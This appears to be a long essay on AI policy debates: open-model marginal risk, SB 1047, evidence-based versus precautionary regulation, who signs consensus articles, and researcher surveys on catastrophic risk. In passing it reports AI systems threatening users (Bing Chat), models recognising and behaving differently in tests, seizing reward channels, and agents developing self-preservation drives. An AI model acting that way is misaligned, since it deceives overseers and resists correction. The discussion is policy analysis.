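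Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They found little added risk from models that search software for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. That conclusion assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Somebody should repeat the February 2024 analysis, because AI agents have since broken into a real company's systems. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, meaning that those studies did not establish an increase in risk by themselves. They did not claim that the studies were wrong.

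In October 2024, Science published *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a three-page policy article that shares its title and ten authors with a Stanford policy brief (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a rule can hurt developers of open models most without mentioning them. For example, if developers are liable for whatever their models produce, a company that controls access to its model can block some users, but a company that has published its weights cannot. The brief also points out that licensing only the models that take the most computing power to train would miss the image generators used to make fake sexual images, because those generators take far less.

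On biological weapons, the brief criticises studies that counted "dangerous" answers from chatbots without acknowledging that the same information was on Wikipedia. It adds that an attacker would have to make and spread the pathogen, so governments might do better to screen customers who order genetic sequences. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, but it is less reassuring about a model that can help with the laboratory work.

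Marginal risk is a useful measure, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model. No single release adds much risk, but by the tenth model the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would never find a reason to act. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet of 2022, would avoid this.

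Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of an open release against its benefits or cover unforeseen risks. They also leave out AI takeover, which they call speculative, so the framework does not address the main concern of the two 2024 articles in Science on advanced AI.

Waiting for evidence is also most dangerous with open release, since a developer cannot withdraw published weights if the evidence later shows that the model is harmful. But precaution has a drawback here too. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that existing standards mostly reflect the practices of closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control who uses their models.

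### SB 1047 and the "high evidentiary standard"

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. On 24 September, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that any "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of the risks that meets "a high evidentiary standard". Newsom vetoed the bill five days later and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", though nobody has shown that the statement influenced him.

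The researchers did not define "highly committal" or "high", the terms that determine what their principle would rule out. They did expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted an early warning system to detect them. They also proposed a "blueprint" matching possible developments, such as a particular capability or a proven harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about what AI will be able to do could still agree on how to respond if a given development occurred.

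Some observers questioned the motives behind the sudden popularity of the phrase "evidence-based policy". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that many people calling for it were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. It suggested that, in practice, demanding evidence meant ignoring such risks until more was known. This may be true of some supporters, but their motives do not make the principle wrong.

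### Why the evidence may be missing

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) published the most detailed reply that February, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that governments make it harder to get if they demand too much of it before acting. Krueger had also signed the May 2024 article in Science.

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so outsiders could not learn why it had happened.

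Companies also have legal reasons to avoid writing down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning American businesses that if an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design fault, an opposing lawyer could use the email in court. Without a duty to document dangers, a company that looks for them may be worse off than one that does not. A regulator who waits for published evidence would then know least about the companies with the most dangers to hide.

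The evidence is also uneven. It is easy to check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but much harder to detect the subtler associations it makes between groups and words. There is no data on disasters that have never happened, however likely they are. Industry also does much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most accepted papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

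Casper and colleagues mainly propose dividing regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces that understanding.

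They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering the most advanced models, requiring outside risk assessments, documenting shutdown procedures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print unlabelled quotations from a 1965 congressional witness on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter about SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed, since the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. No comparable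 evidence exists for loss of control over AI. The comparison therefore supports opening companies' records more than it supports any particular restriction on their models.

AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes as another difference that some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own technology. It adds that they may do so partly to gain influence over the rules.

Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and the data company Databricks. A later note on the statement said that several signatories had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. When the group published in Science the following year, the acknowledgments listed company roles for eight of the 20 authors, which is a point in favour of the journal's disclosure rules.

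The reply's weakest assumption is that process rules almost always impose little burden. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some companies doing unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". But one of their 15 goals is to label AI-generated content. The October 2024 Science article warned against such a requirement because a developer that has published its weights can't make other people keep the labels. The rule could therefore amount to a ban for that developer.

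### The California report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to advise the state on generative AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June. Eight of its contributors, including Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, also co-wrote the Science article on evidence-based policy, published six weeks later. Bengio and Hadfield, who had argued in Science for stricter rules, were among those who reviewed the draft report.

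The most important passage defines evidence. In medicine, evidence-based policy often prioritises randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues decided that the science of AI was too immature for this and accepted a wider range of evidence, including historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Their definition includes predictions as well as observed harm. If a model shut down a realistic copy of a power grid in a test, California would have evidence of a risk even though no real grid had failed.

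This is a much lower bar than the one critics of SB 1047 used. Casper and colleagues quote a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Under the report's definition, evidence could exist even without casualties.

The recommendations follow what the report calls "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems, and the state would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators so that others could check that information. The report also recommends adverse event reporting, which collects reports of harm after release, as regulators do for medicines. Existing agencies could act on many of these reports without new powers.

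The report does not argue for or against any particular bill, so it is unclear whether SB 1047 would have met its standard. It also gives no rule for weighing a worrying simulation against an uneventful year of real use, so a governor who wanted to reject a bill could cite whichever supported that decision. But the recommendations were specific enough for legislators to use, and California passed a narrower law on frontier AI, SB 53, that September.

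### The Policy Forum of July 2025

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* appeared in Science on 31 July 2025. Bommasani and his co-authors no longer asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted rules that committed them to a course of action. They acknowledged that people had used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples, and cited the article by Casper and colleagues. The 17 signatories of the 2024 statement wrote the article with three people who had worked on the California report.

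"Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" notes that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies mostly on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. The article does not choose between these standards for AI, but it calls for evidence that is credible and useful for decisions. It recommends identifying new dangers by their marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond existing technologies. It also notes that AI, unlike medicine, has no established system for grading studies.

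Most of the article is about how governments can produce evidence:

- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outsiders. The testers should disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.
- Large AI companies should have to disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to governments, since journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm.
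- Governments should monitor harm after release. No standards yet settle who must report an incident, what counts as one or who should hear about it.
- The law should protect outside researchers who act in good faith. To measure misuse, researchers often have to get round a model's safeguards, which breaks the company's terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit.
- Governments should strengthen defences that would be worth having without AI, such as more secure software.
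- Scientists and governments should work towards a scientific consensus, including agreement on what remains uncertain.

These recommendations are far more specific than the 2024 milestones, which Casper and colleagues called "unworkably vague". The last is probably the most difficult. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the task to the largest machine-learning conference. That would bring in a lot of expertise, but also the companies whose influence on research worried Casper and colleagues.

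The article is much less clear about when a government should act on the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "if-then protocols", which specify in advance how policy should respond to particular evidence, as some countries already do for disasters or government budgets. They leave the design of these protocols to future work. A government that adopted every recommendation would know much more about AI but would still have to decide how much evidence justifies restricting a model.

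### The evidence dilemma

The Policy Forum takes the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

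This description is fairly neutral, since the report makes no policy recommendations and Bommasani and Casper both helped to write it. But the two mistakes, acting too early and waiting too long, are not always equally bad. A legislature can repeal a useless rule, even if companies and officials who have adapted to it resist, but it can't reverse a pandemic. For harm on that scale, acting early is the better choice, provided that the rule has some chance of working. For a harm such as biased hiring software, a government can often correct either mistake, and waiting a year for a better study may be sensible.

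The report also gives a reason to expect the dilemma to get worse, because models increasingly recognise tests. If tests become less informative as models become more capable, a government that waits for clear results may wait longest for results on the most important systems.

### One model under both positions

Suppose a company has finished a model, and a laboratory trial of it was as inconclusive as Hong and colleagues' trial. There is no clear sign that the model helps beginners make a virus, but it could still more than double their chances.

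A regulator who supports evidence-based policy would first consider marginal risk. She would note that most of the information is already online, beginners lack practical skill more than knowledge, and companies selling genetic material can screen their customers. She would let the company release the model while she required it to publish its test results, protected outsiders who wanted to run their own tests, and improved the screening.

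A regulator who supports precaution would note that the trial had not ruled out a large effect. The regulator would ask the company to withhold the model, or to release it with safeguards that block dangerous requests, until a larger trial had narrowed the range of plausible effects.

The disagreement depends on how likely the model is to raise the risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that, without the model, beginners have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 10 million people, which is 1,000 deaths a year on average. If there is a 20% chance that the model triples the risk and an 80% chance that it changes nothing, the model adds 400 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that prevent half of these would save 200 lives a year on average, which would justify considerable inconvenience to honest biologists. If the chance that the model triples the risk is only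 2%, the same safeguards would save 20 lives a year.

Nobody knows whether the right figure is 20% or 2%. The first regulator will object that a restriction would rest on a guess, and the second can answer that releasing the model does too.

Both would like a better trial, so for most models the practical difference is what happens in the months before the results arrive. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw it or add safeguards later, so a wrong decision adds only a few months of risk. If it publishes the weights, the added risk is permanent. This suggests a compromise that lets companies release models with inconclusive results through their own services but requires stronger evidence before they publish the weights. Supporters of open models would probably object, because a company could keep a competitor's model closed by arguing that the evidence was still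 inconclusive.

The burden of proof also affects whether anyone runs the trial. If the regulator must prove danger, the company gains little by paying for a study that might prove it. Requiring the company to show safety gives it a strong reason to pay, but also to design a study that finds no danger, so independent researchers would have to run the trial or at least approve its design. The precautionary rule also needs an achievable standard, because tests can't completely prove safety and demanding that they do would amount to a permanent ban.

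Several AI companies took a precautionary approach in 2025. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, they released new models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. A regulator who waited for the results of Hong and colleagues' trial would have received them only after newer models had replaced the ones tested.

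### Where the recommendations overlap

The two sides agree on much of what governments should do first. The table compares the 2025 Policy Forum and the California report with the May 2024 article in Science and the reply by Casper and colleagues.

| Measure | Policy Forum, July 2025 | California report, June 2025 | Casper and colleagues, February 2025 | Science article, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
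| Disclosure of safety information | Required, to governments and the public | Required, under clear standards | Required, with a redacted version for the public | Registration of advanced models with regulators |
| Outside testing | Encouraged before release | Recommended, with legal protection for testers | Required | Required from the start of development |
| Incident reporting | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Required |
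| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | Recommended | Recommended, with rewards for reporting violations | Recommended |
| Power to halt a model | Not proposed | No position on particular laws | May have to wait for better understanding | Governments should prepare it now |

A legislature could therefore adopt most of the first four measures without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is. Whistleblower protection is a particularly good example because it places very little burden on honest companies and provides information that no outside test can.

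There is less agreement on details, such as the training compute thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no solid evidence behind the existing thresholds, and in 2025 they warned against relying on them absolutely. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules, where covering a harmless model by mistake does little damage. The California report calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends changing them over time. That seems right, since without a threshold a student would face the same duties as OpenAI.

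The main dispute is over the last row, but even there, Bommasani and colleagues' if-then protocols closely resemble the rules that Bengio and colleagues want to tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Both groups want governments to choose their response before they have the evidence, but an if-then protocol works only if a test gives a clear result. It would also need to specify what happens if the results are still inconclusive after, say, six months, and whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

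## Who signs these articles, and what consensus means

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on AI security, signed a leading Science article on each side of the dispute over evidence and precaution. She is the only person who signed both the May 2024 article on extreme risks, which has 25 authors, and the July 2025 Policy Forum on evidence-based policy, where she is listed last of 20. In September 2024, four months after asking governments to make developers prove their systems safe, she also signed the statement calling for "a high evidentiary standard".

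These positions can be consistent. Someone may want developers to prove that much more capable future systems are safe and still think that California's 2024 bill lacked evidence. Or she may have supported the general direction of each text without agreeing with every sentence. Either way, a signature shows that a person found an article acceptable, which is probably less than most readers assume.

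### The 25 authors of the May 2024 article

By the first institution that each author of the May 2024 article lists, the 25 worked in six countries:

| Country | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | Berkeley (5), Princeton, RAND |
| Canada | 6 | Toronto (4), Montréal, British Columbia |
| Britain | 5 | Oxford (4), Cambridge |
| China | 4 | Tsinghua (3), East China University of Political Science and Law |
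| Israel | 2 | Hebrew University of Jerusalem |
| Germany | 1 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen |

Sixteen of the authors were at four universities. None was at an institution in Africa, Latin America, India or South Korea, although the article was published for a summit in Seoul. The University of Oxford said in a press release that this was the first time such a large and international group had agreed on priorities for policymakers about advanced AI. That may be true, but being larger and more international than earlier groups doesn't show that this one represents the world well.

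Nineteen of the 25 authors are computer scientists or AI researchers. The others are the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a policy researcher at RAND, and three legal scholars and social scientists (Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao). None is a biologist, although the article warns about pandemic pathogens. Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao had won the Turing Award. Oxford's press release also mentioned "Nobel laureates", though only Kahneman had a Nobel Prize at the time. Hinton won one that October.

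Seven authors reported ties to companies in the acknowledgments of the version that Bengio and colleagues posted. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the group wrote the manuscript. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. Song, Trevor Darrell, Pieter Abbeel and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had founded or helped run other technology companies, such as Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

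Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the only listed companies that the strictest proposals would clearly cover. Those proposals would cost the two companies money, so the three authors with ties to them had little financial reason to sign, unless large developers gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The evidence-based article of 2025, which would require less of companies, listed company roles for eight of its 20 authors. The difference between seven in 25 and eight in 20 is too small to show that either group represents the industry.

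Some authors had other commitments. David Krueger joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, in 2024, which the acknowledgments also list. He now runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These roles are a reason to expect him to emphasise the danger, but he may have taken them because he was already convinced of it.

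### How the group came together

Bengio and colleagues do not explain in the article how they chose its authors. Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, who are listed last, probably coordinated the work, since only their names have an asterisk and Oxford offered only them for interviews. Both were much less famous than the people at the top of the list.

Many of the others had already worked together. The article cites papers that nine of the 25 had written with at least one other signatory. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel had analysed the off-switch problem together, for example, and Krueger had written separate papers with Dragan and with Tegan Maharaj. Four authors (Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) also convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023, the month the preprint appeared. Some invitations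 may have gone through those meetings, though the overlap does not prove it. If signatories were invited by their colleagues, the list represents fewer independent judgements than it has names.

### The Chinese authors and the Tsinghua translation

Three of the four authors at Chinese institutions belong to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue is its dean, Yao chairs its academic committee and Zhang sits on that committee. The institute also supplied a bilingual text of the article by Bengio and colleagues, which Tsinghua's school of public policy published.

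The Chinese version is sometimes weaker than the English. Its sentence on what regulators should require includes the registration of advanced systems and the monitoring of supercomputers but omits whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In the English version, governments should be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, while in the Chinese they should manage it.

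The difference may not be political. The translators kept the warnings about pervasive surveillance and about armies and governments cutting corners on safety, which a censor would probably have removed first. They also dropped a harmless phrase about billion-dollar supercomputers, so at least part of the difference is probably loose translation. But an official who read only the Chinese would learn less about how outsiders could check on companies. Such checks matter most, in China as elsewhere, when the state and the company want the same thing.

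Chinese coauthors weaken two objections that additional American coauthors could not. Without Chinese signatures, an official in Beijing could easily dismiss the article as an attempt to hold China back, and a politician in Washington could object that no serious person in China shares the concern. But the signatures do not commit the Chinese government to anything, and scholars in China cannot criticise official policy as freely as Russell can in the United States.

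### What a longer author list changes

The April 2024 article on long-term planning agents had five authors. Cohen, Bengio and Russell are computer scientists, and Noam Kolt and Hadfield are legal scholars. None worked in China, although the proposal depended on a treaty that China would have to accept. The May article, which Bengio, Hadfield and Russell wrote with 22 others, does not include the April proposal to ban some agents. It cites the April article for the danger that a system might seize its own reward channel or behave differently in a test, but not in its section on governance.

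This fits the complaint that long author lists lead to compromise wording, though the three may never have suggested the ban to the larger group. The phrase "worrying capabilities" also looks like a compromise, because people with very different thresholds can agree to it. A defender could reply that lawmakers should set the threshold anyway, and that a text 25 people accept is less likely to contain one person's exaggeration. That reply works for many of the recommendations, but leaving the trigger for halting development undefined means somebody else has to make the hardest decision.

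The authors did not all fear the same thing either. In the Oxford release, Harari warned about the survival of the species. Philip Torr expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the downsides if people were careful, and named control of society by governments and industry as one of his biggest immediate concerns. Frank Hutter wanted more AI research and few barriers for academics working on less capable open models. An advantage of a broad list is that people who disagree about the danger can still support the same safeguards, but the strongest warning in the article may not be the main concern of all 25.

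Deference to fame is a more serious problem. Oxford introduced the authors by rank, calling Kahneman "the world's most-cited economist." His research on how people misjudge risk was relevant to the argument for preparing early, but it gave him no special knowledge of whether a model could copy itself to other servers. Famous authors help get a minister to read an article, but she should then ask which of them have studied each claim. None of these authors had studied pandemic pathogens.

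A list of signatories also leaves out everyone who disagrees. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, puts the risk of catastrophe from AI close to zero, but a reader who saw only the article would learn that two of the three prizewinners were alarmed. The authors had no duty to include LeCun, since an opinion article argues a case and he can publish his own. The omission matters only if someone presents the list as the view of the field.

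### Three meanings of consensus

In the abstract of their own copy, the authors call the May 2024 article a "short consensus paper", but they acknowledge a lack of consensus about how to manage the risks. Oxford and the Vector Institute also called it a consensus paper in their announcements.

People use "consensus" for at least three things, which differ mainly in how they treat disagreement:

| Kind of consensus | Who takes part | What happens to dissent | Example |
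|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among signatories | People whom the organisers invite | Dissenters don't sign, and readers don't hear of them | The May 2024 article |
| Measured opinion of a field | Members of a defined group who answer a survey | The survey counts it | AI Impacts' surveys |
| Negotiated assessment | Experts whom governments and organisations nominate | The text records it or states the uncertainty | Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |

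Agreement among signatories is the easiest kind to get. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, found almost 20,000 researchers to invite to its latest survey, so 25 authors are about one in 800 of them. An organiser could find 25 signatories for a view that 99% of the field rejected. They might not include three Turing Award winners, but prominent signatories don't show that most researchers agree.

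### What researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the invitations went to people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

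The results support much of the concern in the May 2024 article. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Bengio and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that AI might overtake people in many critical areas by the end of the 2030s. Of the researchers surveyed, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, though this does not show that they would give it a third of the budget.

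There was no such agreement on pace. Asked which speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Bengio and colleagues did not call for a general slowdown, but a government that used its power to halt a model would slow some development, and these answers suggest that researchers would disagree about when it should do so.

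Researchers also ranked the dangers differently. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. But it shows that loss of control would not have been the field's first choice of subject for an article.

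Researchers' opinions have probably changed since December 2024. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is far above 34%, but choosing a preferred speed for AI in general differs from supporting a halt at the frontier, so the gap does not reliably measure how many people changed their minds.

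### How far to trust the surveys

Answers to the extinction question seem fairly robust to wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, three with a median answer of 5% and one with 10%. Estimates of dates depend much more on wording. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years after their date for machines that could do every task. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of these answers is a poor guide to what researchers believe. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

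The low response rate matters more. Depending on what the people who ignored the invitation think, the share of those invited who would put the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%, though neither extreme is likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace and colleagues on the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But that check compares things like where people work, so it can't show what people who didn't answer think about extinction.

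Selection can have large effects. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, just as signatories choose to sign an article about it. Two years of AI progress and small changes in the question also explain part of the difference.

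The dates may also be too early because of who answers the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People outside AI do expect slower progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. But people with strong forecasting records said 2028, so the experts were not the group that expected the fastest progress.

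Brauner is an author of both the 2023 survey and the May 2024 article, so the surveys are not entirely independent of it either. This matters little for the numbers, since anyone can compare the questions with the answers, and an organiser's opinions can influence a count less than they can influence the choice of signatories.

### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed AI experts to learn why they disagree about catastrophic risk and found two clusters of belief. One group sees advanced AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other sees it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The May 2024 article's discussion of loss of control depends on the second view, but its proposals on misuse would make sense to both groups.

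Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of his respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same things, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

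Field's data support this explanation only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also gave participants one of four short texts, including one by Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for disagreement, reading them should have had more effect, though a single passage is not much exposure.

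Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, the same number as signed the May 2024 article, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, and the group disagreed about timing and about what governments should do. Krueger took part in both projects, but interviews have an advantage over a list of signatures because they also show that five people did not name this risk.

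### A negotiated consensus for AI

The IPCC reaches agreement through a much more demanding process, which Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the evidence-based article, describes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors discuss the evidence over several rounds of drafts and outside review, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood or set out the competing interpretations. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

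Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement in a field based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He classes the May 2024 article and his own 2025 article as progress towards consensus among "smaller coalitions of experts", which seems accurate for both.

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Supporters of both positions in Science have worked on it. The senior advisers to the October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), included Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang from the May 2024 article, and Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Gaël Varoquaux from the evidence-based one. However, the report is a review of research, and nobody negotiates its text line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its writers, advisers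 or the governments involved, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. It also reports disagreements, for instance over whether researchers can predict sudden jumps in what models can do.

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to work on forming the missing consensus. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so it could include far more researchers than any author list. He rejects the international AI summits as a venue because their politics change too quickly. Two years after Kamala Harris's speech, her successor as vice president told the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani proposes three pilots: a working group that meets all year, a track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. The working group might begin with technical questions, such as which safety tests are reliable enough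 for a law to require.

Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he would leave out ideological questions such as whether regulation is good. Others will say AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed, and that opponents can often agree on how to measure something before they agree on how much it matters.

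Both replies are reasonable for safety tests but less convincing for extreme risk. Bommasani notes the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme ones. An AI panel that worked the same way might reach agreement on other matters but not on the extreme risks that Bengio and colleagues wrote about. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, yet researchers at the leading companies increasingly publish elsewhere or not at all, so the conference could lack the industry's best evidence. It would also have few biologists and lawyers.

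Bommasani left out the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which the IPCC partly inspired, because its function was still unclear when he wrote. Even if that panel succeeds, the conference surveys would be worth running. They are cheap and would show how many researchers disagree, and more than one in ten researchers might respond if asked at a conference they are already attending.

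## Published replies to the articles

Critics of an opinion article have to publish their objections separately, because its author list includes only people who agree with it. Science and Nature both print readers' letters, including replies to their own opinion articles, but they give these replies much less space than the articles.

### What a letter may contain

| Format | Length | Deadline |
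|---|---|---|
| Letter, Science | Up to 300 words | Three months after the article it answers |
| eLetter, Science | "Brief" | None stated |
| Technical Comment, Science | Up to 1,000 words | Three months |
| Correspondence, Nature (2009 rules) | 300 to 400 words | None stated |

The figures for Science come from *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022), which used rules copied from journals' websites around the start of 2020. Manusights gave the same limits for Letters after checking Science's instructions in October 2026, so those limits have probably not changed. Technical Comments are for disputes over research papers, so critics of a Policy Forum can use only the two shorter formats.

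In 2009, Nature described Correspondence as a forum for readers' reactions, "not for statements by organizations or groups of individuals", and a letter usually had no more than three signatories. The editors chose each letter's title and sometimes cut the text after the authors had seen proofs. Under those rules, 25 researchers could not normally have signed a joint letter disagreeing with an article by 25 others. The rules may have changed since then.

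A 300-word letter is a tenth as long as the longest Policy Forum. That is long enough to dispute a single claim, such as the one-third spending target, but too short to answer a five-step argument or propose a different policy.

The deadline may be a bigger restriction. Letters about the April 2024 article on long-term planning agents were due by early July, and letters about the May article by late August. Much of the best evidence for and against both articles, such as measurements of evaluation awareness, came later. Replies in Science that cited this evidence would have had to be eLetters.

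### How often critics reply, and what replies change

Published criticism of research papers is rare. Hardwicke and colleagues took a random sample of 2,066 research articles published in 2018 in leading journals that accept critiques, and found that only 39 (1.9%) had a critique linked on their web pages. Those 39 articles had 58 critiques. The original authors replied to 44, and maintained their main conclusions in 41 of those replies. Only two critiques led to a correction. The sample excluded opinion pieces, so the rate for Policy Forums and Comments could differ.

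Letters also seem to have little effect on how other researchers use a paper. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 3,000 critical letters, including 480 that Science published from 2003 to 2019 and 238 that Nature published from 2004 to 2019. It found no evidence that a letter changed how often researchers cited the paper it criticised. The letters received a small fraction of the citations that the criticised papers did, mostly from people working on similar subjects, and researchers in more distant fields overlooked them. Ministers' advisers are presumably even less likely to find them.

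Chen and colleagues also found that critics tend to pick papers that are already more highly cited than others in the same journal and more likely to have appeared in the news. The May 2024 article was unusually prominent for a Policy Forum, so it was likely to attract letters.

### Replies to the articles in Science

A general web search finds no letter in Science replying to the May 2024 article, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Search engines may not separately list eLetters, which readers post on the article's page. Short letters are also easy to miss because few people cite them.

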